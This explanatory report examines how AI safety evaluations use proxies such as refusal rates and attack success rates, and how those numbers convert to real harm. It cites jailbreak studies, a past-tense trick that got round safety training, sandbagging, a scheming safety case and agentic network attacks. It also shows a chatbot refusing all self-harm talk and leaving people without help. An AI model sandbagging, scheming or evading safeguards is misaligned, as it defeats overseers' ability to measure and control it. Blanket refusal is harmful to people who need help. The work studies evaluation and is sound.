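# Using observable proxy metrics in place of harm-relevant quantities in AI evaluation reports

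## Why AI evaluations measure stand-ins for harm

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Developers run safety evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and outside auditors run them too. The results are usually scores, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refused, the share of technical questions it answered correctly, or the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to draw out forbidden behaviour that succeed. But many of the people who read these scores must decide whether to release, permit, insure or buy the system, and for that they need to know how much damage it is likely to do.

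Suppose a developer reports that its new chatbot gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts in a safety test, and a reader wants to know how many people the chatbot will hurt. The number of people hurt is the harm-relevant quantity, meaning the quantity a decision depends on. For another decision, it might be losses in dollars or harmful responses per million conversations in real use. The 2% is a proxy, an observable quantity that evaluators measure instead. To get from the 2% to a number of people, the reader needs a conversion, which is a rule that turns a value of the proxy into an estimate of the harm-relevant quantity. Calibration means estimating that rule, either from cases in which both quantities are known or, if there are none, from expert judgement.

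Evaluators are open about using proxies. In an explainer for policymakers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) states that many safety metrics are proxies for the actual risk and therefore measure it imperfectly. But developers seldom explain how their proxy results translate into actual risk.

### Obstacles to measuring harm directly

Serious harms are rare relative to the amount of use, so a test of ordinary size can miss harms that affect many people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could leave a user with a distorted picture of reality. They found the severe form in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain fewer than one on average, but 100 million conversations a day, a volume they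 assume for illustration, would include about 76,000.

Harm from public use also hasn't happened yet when developers decide whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail, because its possible uses are too varied. In one of its examples, researchers got around a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Waiting for injuries to accumulate would provide better evidence, but more people would be hurt in the meantime, a problem the review calls the "evidence dilemma".

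The harm an AI system adds also depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe for the same people. If a chatbot gives someone instructions they would have found online in ten minutes, a test will count the answer as harmful even though it adds little to the damage. CSET points out that capability tests show that a model can supply a piece of information, but not how easily other sources supply it. An AI system can also prevent harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, hold that a full analysis must use net harm, which subtracts any harm the system averts by displacing other causes.

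Much harm leaves no public record. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They searched the OECD's news-based incident monitor and, after removing duplicates and composite stories, found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and other partial sources, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The recorded cases involve deaths or physical self-harm, whereas the estimate counts conversations with an undesired reply, most of which presumably injured nobody. The estimate also assumes that users of other chatbots behave like users of ChatGPT. Even if it is far off, four recorded cases are too few to estimate how often such conversations happen.

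Where records of harm exist, their number depends on how readily people report and how widely they use the system, as well as how much harm each use does. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They warn that public reporting favours acute events that attract lawyers and journalists. Dependence on a chatbot builds up over months in private and rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

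Finally, some harms, like a biological attack, are too dangerous to cause for a test. Evaluators instead measure intermediate things, such as whether the model provides relevant information or shortens the planning of a hypothetical attack. Even testing only the model's own abilities can be hazardous, since it may require the model to carry out certain tasks in weapons development.

### From a test answer to an injury

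A series of events separates the test answer from the injury. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes breaking such a pathway into discrete, measurable steps, from a hazard such as a model capability to a real-world harm, and quantifying each one. For the chatbot, the path runs from output in the test to behaviour in real use, to what a person can do with that behaviour, to a harmful event, and finally to damage. Each step needs its own conversion because each depends on different facts. The table below follows the 2% along this path for an imaginary service with 100 million conversations a year. Every figure in it except the 2% is invented.

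| Step | What the conversion depends on | Assumed value | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test output to behaviour in real use | How often users ask such questions, and whether the model fails as often with them as in the test | 1 conversation in 1,000 raises such a question; the model fails in 2% of these | 2,000 harmful answers |
| Behaviour to what a person can do | Whether the answer is correct, usable and hard to find elsewhere | 1 recipient in 20 gains an ability they lacked | 100 people |
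| Ability to harmful event | Whether the person wants to act, and what stops them | 1 in 10 acts and succeeds | 10 events |
| Event to damage | How many people each event reaches, and how badly | 2 injuries per event | 20 injuries |

If only one conversation in 10,000 raised such a question, the total would drop to two injuries, with the test result unchanged.

The table suits misuse, where one person uses the system against others. Other harms follow a similar path, but the steps differ. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can show whether a system tends to produce false statements, but whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who uses the system, in what setting, and whether the application clearly marks synthetic content. Damage to public knowledge also depends on how people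 share information and on institutions that check facts. The paper therefore sorts evaluations into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

Reported incidents show that harm can depend heavily on the later steps. In one case that Jiao and colleagues describe, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector's mistake was ordinary, but the consequences were severe because the procedure sent armed officers without first having a person confirm the alarm. An accuracy score for the detector does not measure that procedure. In another case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot persona. Jiao and colleagues observe that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold, so a test that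 grades replies one at a time would miss the harm.

Jiao and colleagues assigned 779 of the 1,331 incidents chiefly to how people and organisations deployed or governed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failure of the model and 59 to the handling of private data. They treat this split as provisional, and their coders agreed only moderately on the causes. The split also covers only incidents that reached the public, so it carries the bias already noted. Even with these limits, it does not match well with what evaluators examine.

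Most proxies measure something near the start of the path from model output to harm. Weidinger and colleagues found that the evaluations available in October 2023 clustered at the capability layer, with few at the human interaction or systemic impact layers. The pattern has lasted. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes current practice as scoring isolated model outputs against fixed test sets, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants remain uncommon. This is in good part because realistic evaluations are slow and need many qualified people, while a fixed set of prompts can be run overnight.

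Data from real use come closer to measuring harm but still fall short. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, yet they measured mainly the *potential* for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or does afterwards. They found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a probable lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

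### The conversion as a formula

When every step is a fixed proportion, the steps multiply into a single number, the conversion factor:

harm = factor × proxy

In the table, each percentage point of harmful answers corresponds to 10 injuries a year, so 2 percentage points correspond to 20.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, work through a calculation of this form with figures from real sources. (A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them.) They start from a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed in 0.6% of adversarial tests concerning copyright. They then multiply by four further numbers:

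- about 1% of real queries are attacks of the relevant type;
- about 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation;
- a medium-sized platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year;
- the mean award of statutory damages is about $31,591.

The product is roughly $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues report to the nearest order of magnitude, as $10,000. The factor is everything in that product except the 0.6%, and comes to about $23,000 a year per percentage point. They are right to present the result as an illustration rather than a prediction, because assuming severe damages, or a platform with a million daily users, raises the liability by two to three orders of magnitude without changing the benchmark score.

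The general form makes those other influences explicit:

harm = f(proxy, exposure, actors, defences)

Exposure is how often the situation that a test probes arises in real use. Actors are the people involved, with their aims and skills. Defences are anything that can prevent an answer from causing damage, such as a content filter or an officer who rechecks the camera image. The function f is not necessarily linear. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm, because nobody has established what real-world amount a unit of the score represents. The function can also have thresholds. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a single capability may pose little risk until it combines with another, so the same gain in a test score can barely matter for one model and matter a great deal for another.

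A proxy and the harm it stands for can even move in opposite directions. In the self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that undesired replies made up about 60% of ChatGPT's responses in the relevant conversations until July 2025, and about 8% by the end of that year. The estimated number of such conversations across all chatbots tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The failure rate for 2025 as a whole fell by almost half from 2024, but the number of conversations with an undesired reply rose by two thirds.

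Some decisions don't require knowing the factor. If two versions of a model would serve the same users behind the same defences, and the simple form holds, the factor is the same for both, so the version with half the failure rate does half the harm. That is enough to choose between the two versions, but not to decide whether the better one is safe enough to release.

### How common the gap is

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) reduce safety to pass or fail rates. Such a rate gives a crude insult the same weight as a workable recipe for poison. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by prior research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on their designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 (68%) test only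 isolated single exchanges. Because they coded the benchmarks by hand, Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative, but no plausible coding error would change the overall pattern. Converting most safety benchmarks' scores into estimates of harm therefore requires information about severity and longer conversations from other sources.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, supports the same conclusion. It examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them unrelated to safety. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score provides evidence about what the test is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers study traits they cannot verify directly, such as personality.

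Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When designers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example.

A test needs construct validity before its scores can be calibrated to harm, but validity alone does not provide the conversion. A test might perfectly measure a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests without showing how many injuries a percentage point corresponds to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice,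 while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Any conversion based only on those scores would have assigned both groups about the same amount of harm.

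## Stating the harm in question and choosing a proxy

Converting a proxy metric into a harm-relevant quantity requires defining both, and the harm-relevant quantity is usually the vaguer one. For example, no measurement could confirm or refute the claim "the model is safe against misuse", because it doesn't specify which misuse, by whom, or how much would be too much.

An evaluator can start with the harm scenarios in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which each combine a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. To make that harm measurable, the evaluator must add a unit, a period, a baseline and an acceptable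 level. The table adds these, using invented values.

| Part of the target | Example | Problem if the evaluator omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Break-ins at water and power companies that interrupt service | A spam email and a blackout both count as misuse |
| Unit | Number of such break-ins | Nobody can compare the result with a limit |
| System | The model as customers get it, with its safeguards and tools | A test of the bare model may describe a different product |
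| Users | People without security training | Experts and novices gain different amounts from the model |
| Period | 12 months after release | The claim never expires |
| Baseline | The same people with search engines and existing AI models | Harm that would have happened anyway counts against the model |
| Acceptable level | Fewer than one additional break-in expected | "Safe" means whatever the reader likes |

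Even careful documents leave some of these out. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls the case unusually explicit for the field. But the six reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" and had to define it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

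The choice of baseline can be enough to settle a dispute. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. The company replied that other public models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak. There was no agreed way to measure what the jailbreak added. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on which a finding scores zero if public tools give an equivalent result.

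Goemans and colleagues decline to put a number on acceptable risk because they thought tying test results to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that evaluators did not yet have. That is a better reason to distrust a precise estimate than to avoid a numerical target. An evaluator can define the target in break-ins per year and report a range that spans three orders of magnitude, which at least shows readers how much is unknown.

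### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is among the most common proxies for misuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability. Which probability it estimates depends on four choices:

- the success criterion, which defines the responses that count as undesirable;
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests are of interest and how common each is;
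- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, information and resources;
- the aggregation, which combines the results of single attempts into a verdict on each request.

Evaluators rarely have the exact criterion or the full distribution of prompts. They use a judge, which is a person or model that labels outputs, in place of the criterion, and a list of test prompts in place of the distribution.

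Chouldechova and colleagues then give two requirements that together justify comparing two rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this requirement if it compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. The second is measurement validity, which means the reported rates must accurately reflect those probabilities.

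Aggregation is where coherence often fails. The name suggests a share of attempts, but many published rates are shares of requests, and a request counts as a success if any attempt on it works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had in effect 392 attempts per request and the second had one.

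More attempts raise the success rate even without an attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*) gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one response per request, their strictest judge counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%.

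The right aggregation depends on the harm. If the concern is that a user who asks once will get a dangerous answer, the evaluator needs the success rate per response. If the concern is a determined attacker, the evaluator needs the chance of at least one success within the number of tries the attacker can make before someone intervenes. The average rate per response is not enough to calculate this chance. An average of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, in which case 50 attempts per request would succeed at least once for 39% of requests. Or it could mean that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, in which case the figure after 50 attempts would still be 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, across most settings of a model, the average success rate per response stayed near 20% while the share of requests with at least one success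 in 49 responses rose considerably.

Changing the test conditions can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. Against one model, Nguyen and colleagues measured 64% for one method and 32% for another. After they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, the first scored 16% and the second 66%.

Validity problems often start with the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, arguably violate it for seven, and not violate it for two. A model that helps with such requests gets a high attack success rate without endangering anyone.

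The criterion for success can matter even more. For one family of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate of 96.0% when they counted any response without a listed refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model had to judge the response specific and convincing. When they read 50 of the responses from one model, 31 only restated the request. Judges also make mistakes, and at different rates for different models, so the count can be wrong even when the criterion is sound.

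*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) makes most of these choices explicit. It limits its claims to single-message text attacks on eight openly downloadable models, and it tests each model on the same 264 prompts with and without an attack. The share of unsafe responses was 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% with one. This comparison is coherent because the prompts and grading stay the same. But the benchmark uses 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards regardless of what people actually ask, so 18.65% is not the rate at which users or attackers get unsafe answers.

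### Counting only actionable harm

An attack on a model can count as successful without producing anything that would help someone do harm. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automatically generated attacks to each of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks sought instructions for explosives, a phishing email and help with breaking into a computer system. A language model scored each response on the usual metric, how fully it engaged with the request. By that measure, the attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 40.0% of the time against Claude.

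One of the researchers then read every response that the judge had counted as a success and kept only those with concrete, executable steps for causing harm. The rates fell to 45.8% for GPT-4o and 0% for Claude. Many of the Claude responses counted as successes were structured refusals that the judge had misclassified as compliance.

The zero comes from one person reading responses once, with no log of the individual decisions, so nobody can check how often a second reader would agree. The reader also skipped responses that the judge had scored as failures, some of which may have been harmful. As a check, Riegler and colleagues had three automated graders apply a published rubric that gives credit for partial compliance. The graders rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's responses as harmful, and between 13.6% and 44.0% of GPT-4o's. The grader with the lowest figures had declined to score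 some responses.

All the graders rank the two models the same way, but they disagree about the size of the gap, which is needed to convert the rate into harm. If harm is proportional to the rate, Claude does about two thirds as much harm as GPT-4o according to the usual metric, between 11% and 27% as much according to the three graders, and none according to the human reader. A buyer who rejects any model with an attack success rate above 30% would reject both and not learn that they differ so much. Riegler and colleagues concede that "actionable harm" has no agreed definition, so an evaluator who uses it should publish the criterion and have at least two people apply it.

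### One score, several behaviours

Even a well-judged rate can mix behaviours that lead to different harms. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single trait that one score can measure. They used results from HELM Safety, a Stanford test suite with four datasets that plausibly target refusal. Nearly every model passes nearly every item on three of the datasets, so they audited the fourth, HarmBench, with 398 items and 81 models.

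If one trait drives the results, a statistical model should be able to predict them from a single refusal ability for each AI model and a few properties of each item, such as its difficulty. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different statistical models predicted them. The best single-ability model had a log-loss, a standard measure of prediction error, of 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text reduced this to 0.258.

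The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what the model memorised in training. Without them, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the improvement was small (0.278 for two, 0.293 for one). The case against a single score is therefore strong for the benchmark as a whole but weaker for direct and contextual requests, because models' abilities on those two correlate at 0.785. The audit's evidence is also limited, since many of the 81 models share a developer and two language models did the grading.

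The copyright items make up a quarter of the test, which is a problem for anyone converting the score to harm. A model that goes from passing 50 of these 100 items to passing 90 gains 10 percentage points overall, even if its responses to requests about weapons don't change. Anyone who applied a single conversion factor to the total would wrongly conclude that injuries had fallen. The score for the requests closest to the stated harm is a better proxy than the total.

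### Closeness, cost and speed

A proxy closer to the harm requires less inference to convert into an estimate of that harm, but it usually costs more and takes longer to measure. For the break-ins at utilities, the cheapest option is a fixed set of prompts, which anyone can rerun on each new version. Capture-the-flag exercises are closer to the harm. In these, the model must find a string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a computer can grade the result. An experiment in which non-experts attempt such exercises with and without the model is closer still.

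Goemans and colleagues describe such human experiments as expensive and hard to do well, partly because volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation. The experiments can also miss attacks by a skilled person who builds an automated agent around the model, which automated tests cover better. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that large studies can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week. It suggests using cheap benchmarks to forecast human-trial results for minor new versions, and reserving the trials themselves for spot checks and cases where the forecast is worrying.

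When the real task is too dangerous to test, the evaluator needs some reason to believe that a safe substitute predicts performance on it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes first checking that the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an *R*² above 0.25 on new data. *R*² is the share of variation that a prediction explains, so a proxy could pass while leaving almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. That may be enough for screening, but it is a weak basis for a numerical estimate. Applying the proxy to the dangerous task is still an extrapolation, because that task remains untested.

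Combining many easy-to-run tests does not reliably make them a better measure of the harm. Researchers can use statistical methods to extract a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the capabilities existing methods extract often reflect little more than model size.

### Tests that can only support "cannot"

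Some proxies can help rule out a harm but cannot establish it. Suppose a harm requires the model to find weaknesses in software. If the model cannot find them even in an easy exercise, it cannot cause the harm by that route. If it can find them, the harm may still not follow, since an attacker also needs a motive, access and a way past the defences. Such a proxy is attractive because, when the model clearly fails, the evaluator doesn't have to estimate a conversion factor between the proxy and the harm.

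*Safety Cases* (2024) lists what such an inability argument must establish. Testers identify strategies by which people or the AI system itself could cause unacceptable outcomes. They then design proxy tasks that the model must be able to do to carry out any of those strategies. The model must fail the tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at them), and the fine-tuning must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must also remain incapable for as long as it is in use. Finally, the testers must be about as good at finding strategies as the model's users.

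Goemans and colleagues add a threshold, which in their example is that the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators therefore need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that fails these is unlikely to manage harder ones. They also warn that developers under commercial pressure have an incentive to choose tasks their model performs badly on.

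Weak elicitation is a common reason the argument fails. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools or training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method describes only a test configuration. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model's pass rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the software around it. In their own experiment, a very small model alone triggered none of the nine flaws planted in a program, while a system built around it found all nine. They had tuned the system on those nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. But the model's score of zero would still have been a poor measure of what an attacker could build with it.

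A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for 2024 models, but Riegler and colleagues now cite it as one reason to treat a developer's capability result as a lower bound.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of tasks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line, shows that a score of 0% can come from a fault in the test, such as a faulty grader or an environment that the agent cannot reach. Even among the 78 tasks it certifies as unsolved, 53 had only one recorded run of the reference solution.

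A low rate of harmful actions can also come from a lack of ability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studied AI agents that operate phones and, in 200 test cases, removed the screenshots they relied on. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. The agents had become less able to act, and nothing suggests they had become more careful. A rate that is low for this reason may rise as soon as the agent improves.

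The argument also fails if the harm can bypass the step that the test covers. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both expert-level stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The external reviewers looked for past cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

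Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, and both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate action by an AI. But the CrowdStrike failure alone refutes DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A model with permission to change critical software might cause severe harm with one bad change that nobody catches, and tests of stealth would not measure that risk.

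Inability arguments also fail as models improve. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Later that month it reported that an OpenAI model had completed the attack in 2 of 10. An evaluator can no longer argue that such models are unable to carry out the attack, and has to estimate how much harm the ability is likely to cause.

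## Checking that changes in the proxy predict changes in harm

A developer with a new safeguard or a retrained model wants to know whether the change will reduce harm. The developer can use a proxy to predict this only if changes that improve the proxy also tend to reduce the harm, which may not be true even when the two look closely related. Medical researchers learned this at the end of the 1980s from a trial in which heart drugs improved the proxy but killed patients.

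### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A clinical trial that counts deaths can need thousands of patients and many years. To save time, researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, and call it a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a variable is a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. He turned this into two main criteria:

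- patients with different values of the surrogate must differ in their risk of the true endpoint;
- among patients with the same surrogate history, the risk must not depend on which treatment they received.

The second criterion is demanding because it requires the treatment to affect the endpoint only through the surrogate. If a cancer drug shrinks tumours but is also toxic enough to kill patients, tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival.

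Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal rate might work for comparing two methods of refusal training, but it wouldn't reflect the benefit of banning abusive accounts, which can reduce harm without changing the chatbot's replies.

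Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them with drugs would save lives. The investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the proxy improved by design. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reports the final death counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early and could not explain the excess deaths.

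The result is specific to the patients in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, accepts that the trial justified a warning for patients who have had a heart attack, but criticises doctors for extending the warning to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A proxy that fails for one group of patients or treatments may still work for another.

### The surrogate paradox

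*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper showed that several formal criteria for surrogates do not rule this out.

The number of harmful answers a chatbot gives can fall while the harm they cause rises. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers a month, 900 of them to curious users who do nothing with the information and 100 to people who use it to hurt someone. The curious users ask plainly, while the others disguise their requests. The developer installs an update that handles plain requests better and disguised ones worse. Harmful answers to the curious users fall to 500, and harmful answers to the others rise to 150. The total falls from 1,000 to 650, but the number of answers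 used to hurt someone rises by half.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of surrogates in another field, describes three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting this danger. As the review presents them, they require only knowledge of how the treatment works, not outcome data. All three apply to AI safeguards.

- Could the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? A chatbot that refuses every conversation about self-harm will score well on refusals, but it may leave people in a crisis without help.
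- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Wealthy developers may have both better test scores and more staff watching for misuse, in which case the staff may be what reduces the harm.
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? This is what happened with the disguised requests.

If the answer to each question is "probably not", the proxy deserves more confidence. But these answers are judgements, and this method will miss any route to harm that the evaluator has not thought of.

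### Four claims about a proxy

Calling a proxy "validated" can mean several things. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) distinguishes four claims, each with its own kind of evidence. The table adds the decision each claim can support.

| Claim | Typical evidence | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people about single outputs | People label some of the same outputs | Whether the judge can replace human labelling |
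| The benchmark ranks models as people do | Scores and human preferences for many models | Which of several existing models to choose |
| Proxy and outcome go together within individuals | Both measurements for the same people | Which people need attention |
| Changes in the proxy predict changes in the outcome | Both changes, for many past interventions | Whether to adopt a new change on the proxy alone |

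The last claim, that an intervention's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on harm, is called trial-level surrogacy because in medicine each intervention has its own trial. An evaluator relies on this claim when they say that a new safeguard will reduce harm because it improved a test score. Evidence for the other claims can't replace evidence for this one.

People's approval of an output doesn't show that the output helps. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) describe a study of health workers who used a language model to help decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with the model's help, but they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. Raman and colleagues argue that a benchmark alone can't check whether a proxy predicts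 the outcome, because the outcome depends on what people do after the conversation.

Model rankings are also a weak guide because they depend on the benchmark and on which models it covers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. A small Llama model scored best at not carrying out harmful tasks, but in another test it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. This disagreement doesn't discredit any of the benchmarks, since they cover different behaviours, but it does mean that a buyer can't substitute one for another.

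Wang and colleagues also show that a correlation measured on a small set of models can easily be misleading. Among the first seven models, those that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among all 18, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

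The link between proxy and outcome within individuals is the easiest to mistake for trial-level surrogacy, but it doesn't show what happens to the outcome when someone changes the proxy. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) uses this link to make an estimate more precise when every person has a proxy value and a random subset also has a measured outcome.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Among patients who received drugs before surgery, those whose detectable cancer cleared completely later had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how often the cancer cleared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events (*R*² = 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

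For a different proxy, survival without a recurrence, the corresponding *R*² for overall survival was 0.85 in one type of breast cancer, after Buyse and colleagues excluded one outlying trial. A proxy this good is useful because it can be measured sooner. A fifth of the patients had relapsed or died after about 6 years, whereas it took about 13 years for a fifth to die.

Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for the first proxy's failure. The treatments may have had other effects on survival. Patients with less advanced disease tend to do well on both measures, regardless of treatment. And doctors may treat patients more aggressively after surgery when the first drugs have not cleared the cancer, which narrows the gap between the treatments. Users of AI systems similarly adjust their prompts in response to a new model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses this behaviour and concludes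 that a comparison on fixed prompts cannot by itself predict the result of a live experiment.

Schultzberg uses two small constructed cases to prove that the two kinds of link are independent. In one, every intervention raises the proxy by 1 or 2 points. In half of the interventions, users with a higher proxy value do better, and the average outcome rises by 1 point. In the other half, those users do worse, and the average outcome falls by 1 point. Within each experiment, the proxy accounts for the entire effect, as Prentice's criteria require. But when a team sees the proxy rise by 2 points, there is a 50% chance that the intervention lowered the average outcome.

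In the other case, every intervention changes the average proxy and the average outcome by the same amount, but the two are unrelated among users of the same version. The proxy then predicts each intervention's effect on the average outcome exactly, although it can't be used to predict which users of a given version will do well.

### Learning the link from past changes

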